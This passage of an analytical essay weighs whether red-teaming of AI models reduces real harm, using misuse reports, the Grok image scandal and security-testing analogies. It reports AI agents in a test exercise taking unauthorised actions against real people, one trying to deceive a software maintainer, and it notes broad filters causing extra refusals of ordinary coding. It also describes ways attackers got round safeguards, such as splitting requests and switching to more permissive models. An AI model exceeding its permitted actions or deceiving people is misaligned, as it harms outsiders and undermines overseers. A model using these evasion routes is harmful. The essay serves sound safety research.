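The case also suggests that jailbreak tests tend to miss how attackers combine techniques. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score, although it used only 30 known attack techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude chain those techniques with little human help. A red team that scores one request at a time could measure the refusal rate for every technique and still learn little about such a campaign.

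### Stopped, slowed or missed

Later misuse reports give a more varied picture. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers scams and influence operations. The table compares four of their cases with GTG-1002.

| Case | What the safeguards did | What happened next |
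|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's espionage | Missed it at first, then detected it | The group had already got into a handful of organisations |
| Iranian surveillance software | Refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests | The user split the work into smaller requests, which the safeguards handled less consistently |
| Guided weapons in Yemen | Blocked many requests but not all | The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
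| Bird flu experiments | Blocked the high-risk work on stronger models | The researcher used weaker models |
| Campaign against a Japanese politician | Refused to help plan it | The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT |

The Iranian case is the most useful for judging red-team results. A system card could have accurately reported a 90 per cent refusal rate for openly malicious requests, but the user could stop making them and split up the work instead. That took extra effort, so the safeguards may have slowed the user down, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much.

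The weapons case is harder to interpret. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, and within hours of the failed test firing the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. The blocked requests may have contributed to the failure, but rockets fail for many reasons. The group had also built simulation software that didn't depend on Claude, so banning its accounts may not have ended the programme.

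The bird flu case comes closest to showing that a safeguard limited harmful help. A researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve spent several weeks planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Because Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help, far less than a stronger model would have. Anthropic had repeatedly red-teamed its classifiers against biological requests, so testing can reasonably be given some of the credit. However, the estimate is Anthropic's own, and the company doesn't claim the researcher meant any harm.

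Anthropic also reports no malicious use of its Fable and Mythos-class models, which have its strongest safeguards, except in one case of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities). The safeguards may have deterred attackers, but attackers also had much less opportunity to misuse these models than the older ones. Fable 5 was on general sale for only about two of the nine months, and Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners.

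Anthropic says it chose notable cases for these reports rather than typical ones, so someone who gave up after the first refusal wouldn't appear. Neither would an attacker whom nobody noticed. The cases can show that safeguards sometimes fail and sometimes hinder attackers, but not how often either happens.

### When a refused attacker goes elsewhere

A developer counts a refusal as a success even if the attacker then gets the same help from another company. Misuse reports contain direct evidence of this displacement.

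In May 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its developers had built a system that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The operator later added a check to send forbidden requests to a more permissive model instead of Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because the operator had described the problem as excessive refusals.

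OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also reports that the company was increasingly finding threat actors who appeared to use several models. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and described a wider operation that ran Chinese open-weight models on its own computers. Nobody can withdraw models run this way or stop their use by banning an account. The cost of breaking leading commercial models also varies more than a hundredfold, and Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker stopped by one could therefore look for another that is easier to break.

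A model's refusal can still reduce harm when people switch to another model, if that model helps them less. Suppose 100 swindlers each have a 10 per cent chance of robbing someone with the best model, for an average of ten victims. The developer blocks them, 20 give up, and the other 80 switch to a model that gives them a 5 per cent chance. The expected number of victims falls to four. If the second model is as good as the first, it falls only to eight.

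The benefit therefore depends on how much less capable the best unprotected model is than the best protected one. The gap seems to have been large for the bird flu researcher, at least among Anthropic's own models, but it is probably close to zero for a scammer who wants a message translated. One developer's red-teaming will do the most good when only a few models have a dangerous ability and all of them are well defended.

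Some evidence suggests that attackers have to work to get around safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, partly to get help with weapons and planning attacks. An organisation would have little reason to teach this if models never refused. But once a method works, trainees can copy it with little effort.

### Harder attacks and actual harm

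Making a task harder reduces harm only if the attacker needs the model's help. After ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, the same user asked it to edit a report on what was clearly the same operation. OpenAI found videos with no more than four views, and the most popular image it found on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user said that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

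The campaign may have failed because it lacked an audience, rather than because of the refusal. In a separate Russian operation described in OpenAI's report, someone used one prompt to generate seven posts for X. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. The same model wrote all the posts, so the difference was probably due to the size of the audience. Taking down popular fake accounts may do more to limit propaganda than refusing to write it.

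Scams raise a similar problem. OpenAI banned a network, probably in Cambodia, that used its models to pose as a dating agency and was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. Some of its requests were for translations, advertisements and help with accounts, which a model should normally provide. Even if a red team verified that ChatGPT refuses to write an obvious scam, that might not make much difference to a business like this.

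### Grok and a failure that needed no jailbreak

In early 2026, users of the social network X got xAI's Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real women into sexualised images, and some did the same with pictures of children. A plain request was often enough, without a jailbreak.

The failure was foreseeable, because apps that generate fake nudes from photographs had existed for years and this was one of the best-known abuses of image generators. An hour of testing with consenting adults' photographs could have revealed the problem with adult images. Either xAI's testers never tried such requests, which would be a serious gap in their threat model, or they did and somebody launched the feature despite the results. In both cases, the company failed to fix an easily found problem before launch.

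After a public outcry, X first limited image generation on the site to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The first measure reduced the number of people who could make the images and made those people easier to identify, but paying users could still make them. The second addressed the failure itself, but only after victims had supplied the evidence that a red team should have produced.

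The case suggests that red-teaming could prevent a lot of harm when a failure is common, easy to test for and easy to block. It can't show how often red-teaming does this, because an image generator that a company fixed before launch would not have made the news.

### What computer security can teach

Companies have paid people to break into their computer systems for much longer than they have paid people to attack chatbots. In a penetration test, hired experts try to get into a network and may find a way in that nobody had noticed. A bug bounty can bring in reports of flaws from people the company would never have hired. Companies can count the flaws found through either method and measure how long repairs take, but they can't directly count the break-ins prevented.

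A company can also pay for a report of a real flaw, fix it, and still be the victim of the person who reported it. Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had infiltrated and extorted. The attacker also seemed to study bounty submissions for clues about particular targets. This is one criminal's account, so it isn't evidence of how bounties perform on average.

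Security testing can also supply attackers with tools. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source software made for penetration testers rather than custom malware. Defenders use the same software to find weaknesses first, so publishing it may still do more good than harm. AI red-teamers face the same trade-off when deciding whether to release a program that generates jailbreaks, though companies that run commercial models can use it to train their classifiers.

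The analogy with computer security holds best for the software around a model, where a repair usually removes the flaw for good. It is weaker for the model itself and for measuring results. Database theft usually leaves traces on the victim's computers, and many countries require companies to report certain breaches. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot may not harm anyone for years, or ever. So even strong evidence that penetration tests prevent break-ins would not show how much harm jailbreak tests prevent.

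### How strong is each link?

For red-teaming to reduce harm, a finding has to lead to a repair, the repair has to make an attack harder, and the extra difficulty has to result in less harm.

| Link | Best evidence | Main weakness | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding to fix | Anthropic redesigned its classifiers after testers exposed two classes of attack | Other developers may ignore reports or not say what they fixed | Good for some developers, unknown for others |
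| Fix to attacker's cost | Experts need longer to jailbreak some newer models | A copied jailbreak is cheap, and attackers can change models | Moderate |
| Attacker's cost to harm | Classifiers confined the bird flu researcher to weaker models | Nobody knows what would have happened otherwise | Weak |

The strength of the first link depends mostly on the developer. The second varies with the type of misuse, because developers have worked far more on biological weapons misuse than on romance scams. The third is weak even where the other two are strong, because the evidence for it comes from a few cases that the companies selected and interpreted themselves.

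Developers could strengthen the third link without leaving anyone in serious danger. When the bank fixes its chatbot to stop it making false refund promises, it could give the new version to a random half of its customers a month before the rest, then compare the two groups' complaints. This would measure the effect of one repair rather than of red-teaming as a whole. The bank shouldn't delay the repair for false telephone numbers in this way, because it would knowingly leave half its customers exposed to scammers.

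### What red-teaming costs

The most visible drawback of red-teaming is an increase in refused requests. When a red team finds a gap, a developer often closes it with a broader filter. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, which led to more refusals in ordinary coding. Deciding how strict to make a filter is especially difficult in biology. Anthropic's classifiers let Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, because the research explicitly aimed to weaken a virus. The same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous, but a filter strict enough to stop every such application would also stop work on vaccines.

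Red-teaming can distress the testers. Someone who checks whether a model will describe torture or child abuse has to read the description when it does. Even with automated scoring, people have to judge the unclear cases. An attack success rate doesn't measure the testers' distress, so a developer that wants to account for it would have to ask them.

Money spent on red-teaming can't also be spent on other protections. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. A bounty for universal jailbreaks would not have uncovered the theft, but investigators and better detection of stolen keys might have, and monitoring did catch GTG-1002. A developer that has already run several rounds of jailbreak tests may prevent more harm by hiring another investigator than by paying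 for another round.

In 2026, testing also began to endanger outsiders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Claude models breached three companies during tests. Then, on 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. The institute traced 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

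The people affected included someone who maintains a public software project, whom one agent tried to deceive. The institute doesn't think any real harm resulted. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the classifiers that block malicious cyber activity, so the rate of about 8 per cent doesn't apply to the products customers use. The exercise also measured what the agents could do, rather than trying to get past their safeguards. But anyone who red-teams agents with real tools runs a similar risk.

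The institute now plans to give agents internet access only when a test needs it, to watch tests as they run and block actions outside the agreed limits, and to design tests on the assumption that a capable agent may exceed its instructions. These changes are sensible, and the bank's testers followed the same principle when they used only dummy accounts. But an agent confined to an artificial network may find it easier to recognise that it is being tested, which would make its good behaviour less informative. The institute might not have seen what it called "possible, sustained, and new" if its test had been more tightly closed.
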